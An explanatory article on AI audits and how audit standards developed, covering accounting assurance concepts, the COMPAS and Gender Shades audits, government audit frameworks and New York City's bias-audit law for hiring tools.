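# AI audits and the first standards for conducting them

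## What an audit is and what an audit standard has to settle

An AI audit is a structured examination in which a qualified party checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and tells other people how far they can rely on the result. The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, which the Romans used for the official examination of oral accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Those investors owned companies they did not run, so they needed someone to check the books on their behalf. Employers, regulators and the public now similarly need someone to check AI systems they did not build.

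The AI field adopted the word "audit" before it had agreed on rules for one. As late as January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for conducting AI audits, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Other professions have such norms, and most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from those professions.

### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on anything other than past financial accounts, such as greenhouse gas figures or compliance with a law. An assurance engagement under the standard needs three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

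In an audit of a software tool that screens job applicants, the vendor is the responsible party, since it answers for the tool, and the auditor is the practitioner. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, here the employers who buy the tool and perhaps also applicants and a regulator. The vendor may be one of the intended users but cannot be the only one, because the purpose of the audit is to give someone else confidence. There is often a fourth role, the party who commissions the audit, and the vendor often fills it too.

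The subject matter is the thing under audit, here the way the tool treats applicants. The auditor usually reports on a statement about it, such as a table of pass rates. If the vendor draws up the table and the auditor checks it, accountants call this attestation. If the auditor draws it up, they call it a direct engagement. A direct engagement still involves more than compilation. Someone who only compiles a greenhouse gas statement can take the meter readings as given, but an auditor, according to the IAASB, has to calibrate the meters or test the calibration. For a hiring tool, the logs of who applied and what score they got correspond to the meters.

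Criteria are the benchmarks auditors use to reach their judgement. They have to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Different concrete criteria can each measure something real about the same subject. For example, one firm may measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved, and another by repeat purchases over the next three months.

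A large amount of evidence may not make up for poor quality. Auditors generally trust evidence from outside the audited firm more than evidence from inside it, and what they observe more than what somebody tells them. If the vendor blocks access to evidence the auditor needs, the IAASB does not allow a clean conclusion. The auditor can then qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or resign.

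### Limited and reasonable assurance

No auditor checks everything, so any conclusion may be wrong. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, which differ in how much of that risk remains. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and writes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. For limited assurance on the hiring tool, the auditor might ask the vendor's staff how they computed the pass rates and redo the arithmetic. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would check a sample of the raw logs that the auditor had chosen.

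A hurried reader can easily take the weaker wording for the stronger. And even reasonable assurance is no guarantee, because auditors test samples and most evidence persuades rather than proves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of the "expectations gap" that has dogged financial auditing, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud and the auditors never undertook to do so. (For the companies that build the most capable AI, they propose four AI Assurance Levels instead of two grades.)

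The IAASB holds that a criterion too vague for reasonable assurance is also too vague for limited assurance, the lower grade. An auditor asked to confirm that a tool is "fair" therefore cannot make up for the vagueness of that word by offering only limited assurance.

### Who conducts the audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of audit. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has somebody do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party examines the organisation, as when an employer checks a vendor before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation or a public authority conducts the examination.

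AI researchers use these labels more loosely. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, count assessors as third parties if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department would qualify under that definition, but ISO would call that colleague's work a first-party audit. The difference matters to anyone relying on the report. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

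### What is not an audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a property of a model, system or organisation. Testing a model on a set of chemistry questions is an evaluation. The score can serve as audit evidence once somebody has set an acceptable score and an auditor has checked that the model's score is genuine. Red-teaming is a narrower activity in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill.

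In an impact assessment, people who usually work inside the organisation try to foresee whom a system could affect and how. Inspectors have legal powers. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results, a practice that Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) present as a model for AI in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. Inspection is hard to separate from audit, because ISO counts audits by regulators as third-party audits. An audit may lead to a certificate, a document in which a certification body states that something meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certification body itself is competent and impartial.

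Accountants have a further category, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, that fits a good deal of outside AI testing. The client and practitioner settle the tests in advance, and the practitioner reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what to test and may have to investigate further when something unexpected turns up. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of leading models typically give outside assessors privileged access under one-off contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. The resulting work may be excellent, but by the accountants' definitions much of it is closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an audit.

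"Assurance" is also used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a retrospective, rather punitive check on outcomes, and use "assurance" for constructive work that continues throughout a system's life and covers how people built it. They borrow the distinction from business accounting, but the IAASB treats an audit of accounts as one kind of assurance engagement and excludes consulting from assurance. For comparing standards, it is better to define assurance more simply, as the confidence that an audit gives to people who did not conduct it.

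### What the auditor can reach

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access, and Casper and colleagues take three grades of access from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words. White-box access covers everything in the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and lets the auditor train it further to see what behaviour this reveals. Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results, which an auditor with white-box access may still lack.

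With black-box access to the hiring tool, an auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level of access as the minimum for any AI audit and contrasts AI with human hiring, because an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly and get answers that reflect how it would behave in practice. Those answers show only how the tool behaves on the inputs the auditor tried and the version the auditor received. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases alone.

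The grades of access also have no fixed definitions. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigations after an incident, the grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no access to model internals. Casper and colleagues would class such deployment records as outside-the-box access, and their grey-box auditor does have access to model internals. Readers therefore learn very little from an auditor's report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what that access included.

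### Three kinds of rule under one name

People use "AI audit standard" for three sets of rules. One set contains the requirements that an AI system or its developer must meet, which auditors use as their criteria. In accounting, these are the financial reporting standards; in AI, they include the EU AI Act's requirements for risk management, technical documentation and logs.

Other rules cover how the auditor plans, gathers evidence and words the conclusion. The IAASB's text consists mostly of such rules. Still others cover auditors' competence and independence, and the body that can punish them. For audits of US public companies, that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them for misconduct. A single document can contain more than one type of rule. ISO's guidelines, for example, cover both audit procedure and auditor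 competence.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) observe in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the AI Act calls for audits but gives little guidance on where in a system they should happen, who should take part or what they should examine. They compare this with aerospace, where certification relies on independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so that a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They also reviewed 58 publications on AI audits that extend beyond the model to its surroundings, and found that nearly two-thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search dates from November 2024 and covers one part of the field, but the result is what one would expect when each auditor has to invent the procedure.

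Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards for auditing AI do harm because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. They cite ChatGPT, which in less than a year changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle and produce images. They want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. Their objection is strong against lists of particular tests but weaker against rules on independence or evidence. A rule that the auditor, not the vendor, must draw the sample does not go out of date as fast as the models change.

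### Auditing a "fair" hiring tool

Suppose the vendor advertises its screening tool as fair. Over six months, 600 men and 400 women apply to employers that use it, and the tool sends 300 of the men and 160 of the women to a recruiter. The recruiters later judge that 300 of the men and 120 of the women were qualified. All the numbers here are invented.

| Applicants counted | Men passed | Women passed | Women's rate divided by men's |
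|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Qualified applicants only | 240 of 300 (80%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 1.13 |
| All applicants at one employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All applicants at the other employers | 250 of 500 (50%) | 130 of 300 (43%) | 0.87 |

Audits of the tool can reach different results without anyone making an arithmetical mistake. An auditor who compares overall pass rates and requires the women's rate to be at least four-fifths of the men's will narrowly pass the tool, but would fail it with a threshold of 0.9. A colleague who thinks only qualified applicants should count finds that the tool puts men at a disadvantage, but has to trust the recruiters' judgment of who is qualified, which may be biased itself. An employer looking at its own applicants finds a ratio of 0.60, rather than the 0.80 in the vendor's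 brochure.

In the seventh month the vendor retrains the tool, and every figure in the table now describes a product it no longer sells. The IAASB ordinarily limits conclusions about a process to the period under audit, with no promise about the future. The problem is more pressing with AI, because Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

So nobody can audit the claim that the tool is fair. An auditor can, however, audit the claim that between 1 January and 30 June, version 4.2 of the tool passed women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, counting all applicants at all client employers. This much narrower claim is precise enough to test, but it may not be the right one to test, because it leaves out age, race and disability and would mislead the employer with the ratio of 0.60.

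A standard for such audits would take these choices out of the auditor's hands:

- the measure, and who decides which applicants were qualified if the measure depends on it
- the groups to compare, including combinations such as older women, and the smallest group for which a rate means anything
- whether to count one employer's applicants, all clients' applicants or an artificial test set
- the threshold for the ratio, and the score at which an applicant counts as passed
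- the treatment of applicants who did not state their sex
- the version and settings of the tool, and the dates the data cover

New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, had to settle some of these points by regulation. If a standard leaves them open, someone who may work for the vendor can decide them after seeing the data.

### Six questions for any audit standard

An audit can mislead for reasons other than loose criteria. Anyone who has to rely on audits done under a standard can ask six questions about that standard.

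1. Audited against what? The answer should be exact enough for two competent auditors to reach much the same result.
2. On what evidence and access? This includes what the auditor must do when the company refuses a request.
3. By whom, and paid by whom? Competence and independence both count here, and so does the power of some outside body to remove a bad auditor.
4. How sure? The wording of the conclusion should match the amount of work behind it.
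5. Reported to whom? A full report for the board and a one-page summary for the public can leave very different impressions.
6. Valid for how long? The answer may be a date, or a list of changes to the system after which nobody should cite the result.

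## From outside tests to written audit criteria, 2014 to 2023

### Audits as field experiments

The use of the word "audit" for algorithms comes from housing policy rather than accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field experiments to measure racial discrimination in housing, which became known as audit studies. Researchers later tested employers by sending them equivalent CVs, some under the name Emily and others under the name Lakisha, and comparing the replies. The employers did not know they were being tested. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using this method to test search engines, video sites and online markets.

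Their opening example was SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. It also listed other airlines' flights, and American's staff noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen. The company adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights, including some that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for having the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

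Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would achieve as much with a modern platform. The code is too complex for anyone to predict the platform's behaviour by reading it, that behaviour also depends heavily on users' personal data, and spammers would exploit any ranking rule they could see. So they set out five ways to examine a platform, four of which don't use the code.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
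|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | Companies keep it secret, and the text alone rarely reveals the behaviour |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their search results | Memory is unreliable, and nothing isolates the cause of a difference |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated queries and records the answers | It may break the site's terms and US computer crime law |
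| Sock puppet audit | Creates fake users who differ in one trait | The same legal risk, plus false data in the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people as testers | Cost |

Sandvig and his colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, largely for a legal reason. According to their legal advice, a researcher who ran a script on a website against its operator's wishes was almost certainly breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person paid to visit the same pages probably was not. They found this absurd. Sandvig later joined a lawsuit over the act, and in 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The audit designs have lasted, and a later list of six methods for auditing online platforms, from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, also begins with code audits and user surveys.

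An audit study has little in common with the engagement that accountants describe. The company makes no statement for the tester to check, and it may try to stop the test. The criterion also comes from the law. Landlords may not treat applicants differently because of race, so a tester who finds such a difference has evidence of a violation. Often no such rule covers the ranking of news or videos. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledged that no "accounting standard" for algorithms existed yet, so testers also had to supply the criteria.

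### COMPAS and the choice of error rate

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's article on the test, the vendor Northpointe derived the scores from 137 questions and would not share the specific calculations.

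The journalists could not run the program, so they worked from its past predictions. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched court records to see who had later been charged with new crimes.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the choices behind the result. The team matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found an error rate of nearly 4% in a sample of 400. It counted new arrests within two years because Northpointe's user guide says the score predicts a new offence in that period. It treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because the guide says supervision agencies take more interest in them. It then compared error rates by race for the 7,214 people with two years of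 records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the top two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been scored as a risk. If anything, the bottom row points the other way, since black defendants with a medium or high score were slightly more likely to reoffend than white defendants with such a score. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

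The three rows are mathematically related. The false positive rate, in the top row, equals the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, multiplied by the number of wrong alarms per correct alarm and by the share of reoffenders the score caught. For black defendants in ProPublica's data, that is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 45%. White defendants had only 0.649 reoffenders per non-reoffender. If the second and third numbers had been the same for them as for black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27%, which is still far below 45%. As long as the two groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect score can make all three rows equal.

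An auditor therefore has to decide which row matters more, and the data do not determine the choice. The bottom row matters most for checking whether a judge can read a score the same way for every defendant, but a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to be released cares most about the top row. ProPublica took most of its definitions from the vendor's guide, which made them hard for the vendor to dispute, but it chose to compare error rates itself, following a 2006 study of another risk score. It did not specify how large a gap would count as a failure.

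Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the work. The two-year data included too many reoffenders because ProPublica had applied its cut-off date correctly only to people who did not reoffend. This inflates the arrest rates and the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't change the top two rows or, therefore, the main finding. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had released its data, which few commercial auditors do.

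### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face in a photograph as male or female. Anyone could query these products. None of the companies had published its software's accuracy on the existing tests for this task. Those tests would not have revealed much anyway, because lighter-skinned people made up 80% of the faces in one common collection and 86% in another.

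So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the study then reduced to "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through all three products.

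Overall error rates ran from 6% to 12%, but they concealed large differences between groups. No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, while the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%. The same pattern appeared among the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent and sharp, so the lower average quality of the African portraits probably doesn't explain it.

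The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the press did. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving them, and the other two took about six months. A repeat test in August 2018 used the same portraits to measure the change.

| Product | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | The same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 21 points | 2 points |
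| Face++ | 34.5% | 34 points | 4 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 34 points | 17 points |

The repeat also covered two companies that the first test had left out. Amazon's product was wrong on 31% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, was wrong on 22.5%. This suggests that public naming prompted the companies in the first test to improve, and IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. However, nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse start. Companies could also have tuned their products to portraits of this kind, because the published study described the collection well enough for them to rebuild it, even though they did not have it.

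IBM ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside test found 17%. There was no written rule about which answers to count. IBM counted only those its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Buolamwini and Gebru counted every answer, which is closer to what a customer gets by simply using the label.

The researchers chose everything in this audit, including the groups, the pictures and the measure, and again there was no pass mark. Their choices were productive but narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial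 recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the software to the police. By then the dispute was about whether the police should use such software at all, which error rates cannot settle.

### The audit moves inside the company

Both tests came after the products were in use. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. Most of the team worked at Google. Staff check the product against the ethical principles the company has announced. The audit is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy that has two commissions, a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

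At the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could affect, and they have hardly any contact with the system itself. The product team provides its requirements document and confirms the principles that apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which lists possible harms and rates their severity.

During mapping, the auditors examine people and processes. They record who contributed what, interview the engineers and write up what they learn. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists each way a product could fail and what would follow. With the screening tool, a false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could fail people with autism, or people from places where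 it isn't customary to smile for a formal portrait.

In the third stage, the auditors collect the documents that the developers should have produced and record them on a checklist. The two most important kinds are model cards, which state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or require the product team to write it.

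The auditors begin testing only at this stage, trying to provoke the failures on their list, starting with the most serious. They record the results and fill in a risk chart, which combines the likelihood and severity of each failure into a rating of high, mid or low.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. All the audit's documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to record how they developed a product. The summary report condenses that file. The company might release the photo booth with more varied training data and a screen that asks for consent, and it might delay or drop the screening tool.

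This procedure covers the audit process thoroughly but sets no standard for the result. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close two groups' error rates must be, but answer only that somebody could develop such thresholds, as safety engineers have done for physical risks. Two companies could follow all five stages, find the same gap in error rates, and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

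The more basic objection is that a company's audit of itself gives no assurance to anyone else. The company writes the principles, employs the auditors, decides what to do about their findings and need not publish any of them. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share the company's interests and that their audits can turn into reputation management. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for the broader danger that an audit gives a system credibility it has not earned. Allowing auditors to write missing documents makes the problem worse, because they then check their own work. Independence rules for outside financial auditors exist partly to prevent this.

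Still, internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see, and they can stop a product before it hurts anyone, which neither ProPublica nor Buolamwini and Gebru could have done. Internal auditors' records also give a later outside auditor something to examine. Large companies have internal auditors for their accounts too, but still have to hire external ones.

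### Government auditors write down their questions

Unlike the earlier auditors, public audit offices are independent of the agencies they audit and have a legal right to see the files. But they did not have a set of questions to ask about machine learning.

In November 2020, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning (the date is from the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, announced it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which calls it the first internationally agreed paper of its kind. The white paper drew on the offices' experience with ordinary software projects and on a few pilot audits. There was not much else to draw on, and the UK's National Audit Office admitted in *How to audit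 artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many cases of machine learning in government decisions.

The white paper describes the main risks and adds a catalogue of audit questions, with a spreadsheet to help auditors use it. Much of the catalogue needs no specialist. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article by Beckstrom, the chief data scientist of the Norwegian office's innovation lab, compares the work with any audit of project management. Auditors ask, for example, whether the agency had a clear goal and whether it can maintain the model once the consultants have left. Other questions are technical. For instance, an agency that tests a model on its training data will get better results than the model achieves in use.

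The Norwegian office later applied the catalogue, together with a Dutch framework, to four AI systems in government. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, an attachment to its 2023–24 report, includes some questions that are easier to check than others. An auditor can easily check "Does the algorithm have a clearly defined purpose?" against a document, but the answer to "Is there no undesirable bias in the data source?" depends on what the auditor considers undesirable. To assess bias, the office used guidance from Norway's equality ombudsman and compared errors between groups, such as how many women and how many men a system wrongly selects for an inspection.

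The auditors graded each answer low, medium or high, converted the grades to 0, 0.5 and 1, and reported a percentage for each principle. The percentage is easy to read but can hide a low grade on an important question. Equal treatment has six questions, one of which applies only to systems from outside suppliers. An agency with such a system could score low on whether the data and model lead to discrimination, score high on the other five questions, and still get 83%. Riksrevisjonen calls the figure an "activity level" and warns that a low grade may be good enough for some systems. The warning is fair, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the agency passed.

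The Netherlands Court of Audit published the Dutch framework in 2021. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. That breadth is sensible, since a crude set of rules can deny somebody a benefit just as a neural network can. In 2022 the court applied the framework to nine government algorithms and found that only three met its basic requirements.

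The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its AI accountability framework in June 2021. It has 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions and procedures for the auditor, so the framework gives more guidance on how to audit than a list of requirements would. Agencies mostly set their own pass marks. For monitoring, for example, an agency has to establish how far the data and the model may drift from their original state before it must act, and the framework gives no figure. An auditor can check that the agency set a limit and kept to it, but has little basis for challenging an unreasonable limit.

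In 2024 the office used eleven of the framework's practices to examine a Department of Homeland Security tool that searches cybersecurity data for personal information. The department had fully implemented four of the eleven. The practices it had not implemented at all included documenting where the tool's training data came from. An auditor who only tested the tool could easily have missed that gap.

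### A regulator's audit framework

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, treated AI auditing as a matter of legal compliance. Its *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, a consultation draft from early 2020, describes a framework in two parts. One is a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's own audits and investigations. The other is guidance for other organisations, with "indicative risk and control measures" they can adopt when they use AI on personal data.

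The law's requirements are binding, but the controls are indicative, meaning that they only suggest ways to meet those requirements. A company may comply by other means, so an auditor cannot fail it merely because a suggested control is missing. This flexibility suits a law that covers both hospitals and advertising firms, but it requires the auditor to exercise judgement in nearly every case. Data protection also covers only part of what people worry about in AI, since a system can handle personal data lawfully and still perform its task badly.

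Of the frameworks from these years, the ICO's has the strongest enforcement behind it, because the ICO can investigate and fine organizations. In 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools, like the one in the hiring example above. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or race, and others guessed a candidate's gender and ethnicity from their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations.

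The European audit offices revised their white paper in 2023. The ICO dropped the word "auditing" from the title of its final guidance in July 2020 and updated the text in March 2023. It put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025. The American framework has served as an unchanged standard since 2021. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand and Hoffmann, 2025) discusses other audit offices' continuing search for tools of their own.

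### Criteria with a yes-or-no answer

ForHumanity, a non-profit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, wanted criteria that leave far less to the auditor's judgement. Its volunteers draft certification criteria in the open, usually one set for each law, and write each criterion so that a company either meets it or does not. The collection began with data protection law, has since expanded to cover the EU AI Act, and is still growing. Many criteria require institutions and records, such as a standing ethics committee and written reasons for the committee's decisions. ForHumanity models its audits on financial audits, including the rule that auditors may not sell advice to the companies they certify.

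The case for this form is strong. Two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same answer, which is what accountants mean by reliable criteria. A company cannot persuade its auditor to raise a rating from "low" to "medium". A single failure also stays visible, whereas the Norwegian percentages would obscure it.

Raji and colleagues advise the opposite. They favor checklists, which have a good record in aerospace, but would avoid yes-or-no questions because people answer them by ticking boxes. They would instead ask engineers to describe how they assess ethical risks. Engineers who have never thought about how to assess these risks will find a description much harder to fake than a yes-or-no answer.

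A yes-or-no criterion for the hiring tool could be written in at least three ways. A vendor could satisfy "The vendor has a written policy on bias" in an afternoon. "The vendor compared the pass rates of men and women in the last six months" takes some work, but a vendor with dreadful results would also pass. "Women passed at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, counting all applicants at all client employers" also has a yes-or-no answer, and a vendor whose results fall short can't satisfy it with paperwork.

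Box-ticking therefore comes from what drafters choose to ask, not from the form of the answer. They have good reasons to ask for documents. Everyone can agree on whether a committee exists, but someone has to defend a threshold of four-fifths against people who prefer another number or another way of counting. A body of volunteers has little authority to settle that argument, though it can agree on how to word a requirement for a committee. A company may then meet every criterion without improving its product.

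The Norwegian framework includes open questions such as "How do you guarantee model fairness?" An honest developer should respond with useful detail, but two auditors could easily grade the same reply differently. Such questions belong in the investigation, while the auditor is still finding out what to test. The conclusion that outsiders rely on needs criteria with definite answers, and at least some of those criteria should concern what the system does.

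### An association for auditors

Applying criteria also takes competent people, but in these years anybody could sell an "AI audit". British regulators were still at the discussion stage. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a joint paper from several of them, opens with a warning not to take it as a sign of current or future policy.

In 2023 a group of practising auditors founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to organise the work as a profession, promote common standards for audits and certify good practice. Auditors came from statistics, law, security testing and social science, and "audit" could mean anything from Sandvig's sock-puppet tests to a review of company policies. ForHumanity, meanwhile, was training and examining auditors on its own criteria.

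A voluntary association can write a code of conduct and expel members who break it, but an expelled auditor can keep selling audits because no law requires membership. Members also earn their living from the companies they audit, so they have an interest in standards that clients will accept. Accountants were long in a similar position. In the United States, the profession largely policed the auditors of public companies itself until 2002, when Congress, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do it.

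## New York City's bias audit of hiring tools, 2021 to 2026

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed Local Law 144 (Int. No. 1894-A) in late 2021. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

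The council left much of the detail to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The agency wrote two drafts, held two public hearings and postponed the start twice before settling the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules took effect on 5 July 2023.

### Covered tools

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, label, ranking or recommendation. A computer must have at least partly determined which inputs the software uses and how much weight each one gets, so a scoring rule that a manager wrote by hand is exempt, although the Dutch auditors' framework would include it. Programs that only transcribe interviews or convert CVs between formats are also exempt. The law covers tools that decide who gets an interview as well as those that pick the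 final hire.

Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the tool's output. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A firm that ranks applicants by the tool's score (40%), a manager's rating (30%) and years of experience (30%) needs an audit. If the firm cuts the score's share to 33% and raises the manager's to 37%, it no longer needs one, even though the same software still scores the same people, and applicants cannot see these weights.

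The duty to have a tool audited falls on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. It adds that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model or training data.

### Auditors, data and publication

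An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it also may not work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These employment and financial restrictions end with the audit, so an auditor could join the vendor's staff a week later. The department's definition requires objective and impartial judgement but no training, licence or experience.

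The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real candidates. These may come from several employers, and an employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The auditor may use artificial test data only if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rules do not define. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor may leave out particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this. The rules give little guidance on how the auditor should get access to the algorithm or interpret the results.

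Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and, for each group, the number of applicants, their success rate and the impact ratio. It also states how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after last using the tool, and needs a new audit every year while it uses the tool.

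Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The whole audit consists of two divisions. The first depends on what the tool does.

- If it selects people, the auditor calculates a **selection rate**: the number in a group who move forward, divided by the number in that group who applied.
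- If it scores people, the auditor calculates a **scoring rate**: the number in a group who score above the median of the full sample, divided by the number in that group.

The **impact ratio** is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor calculates it separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

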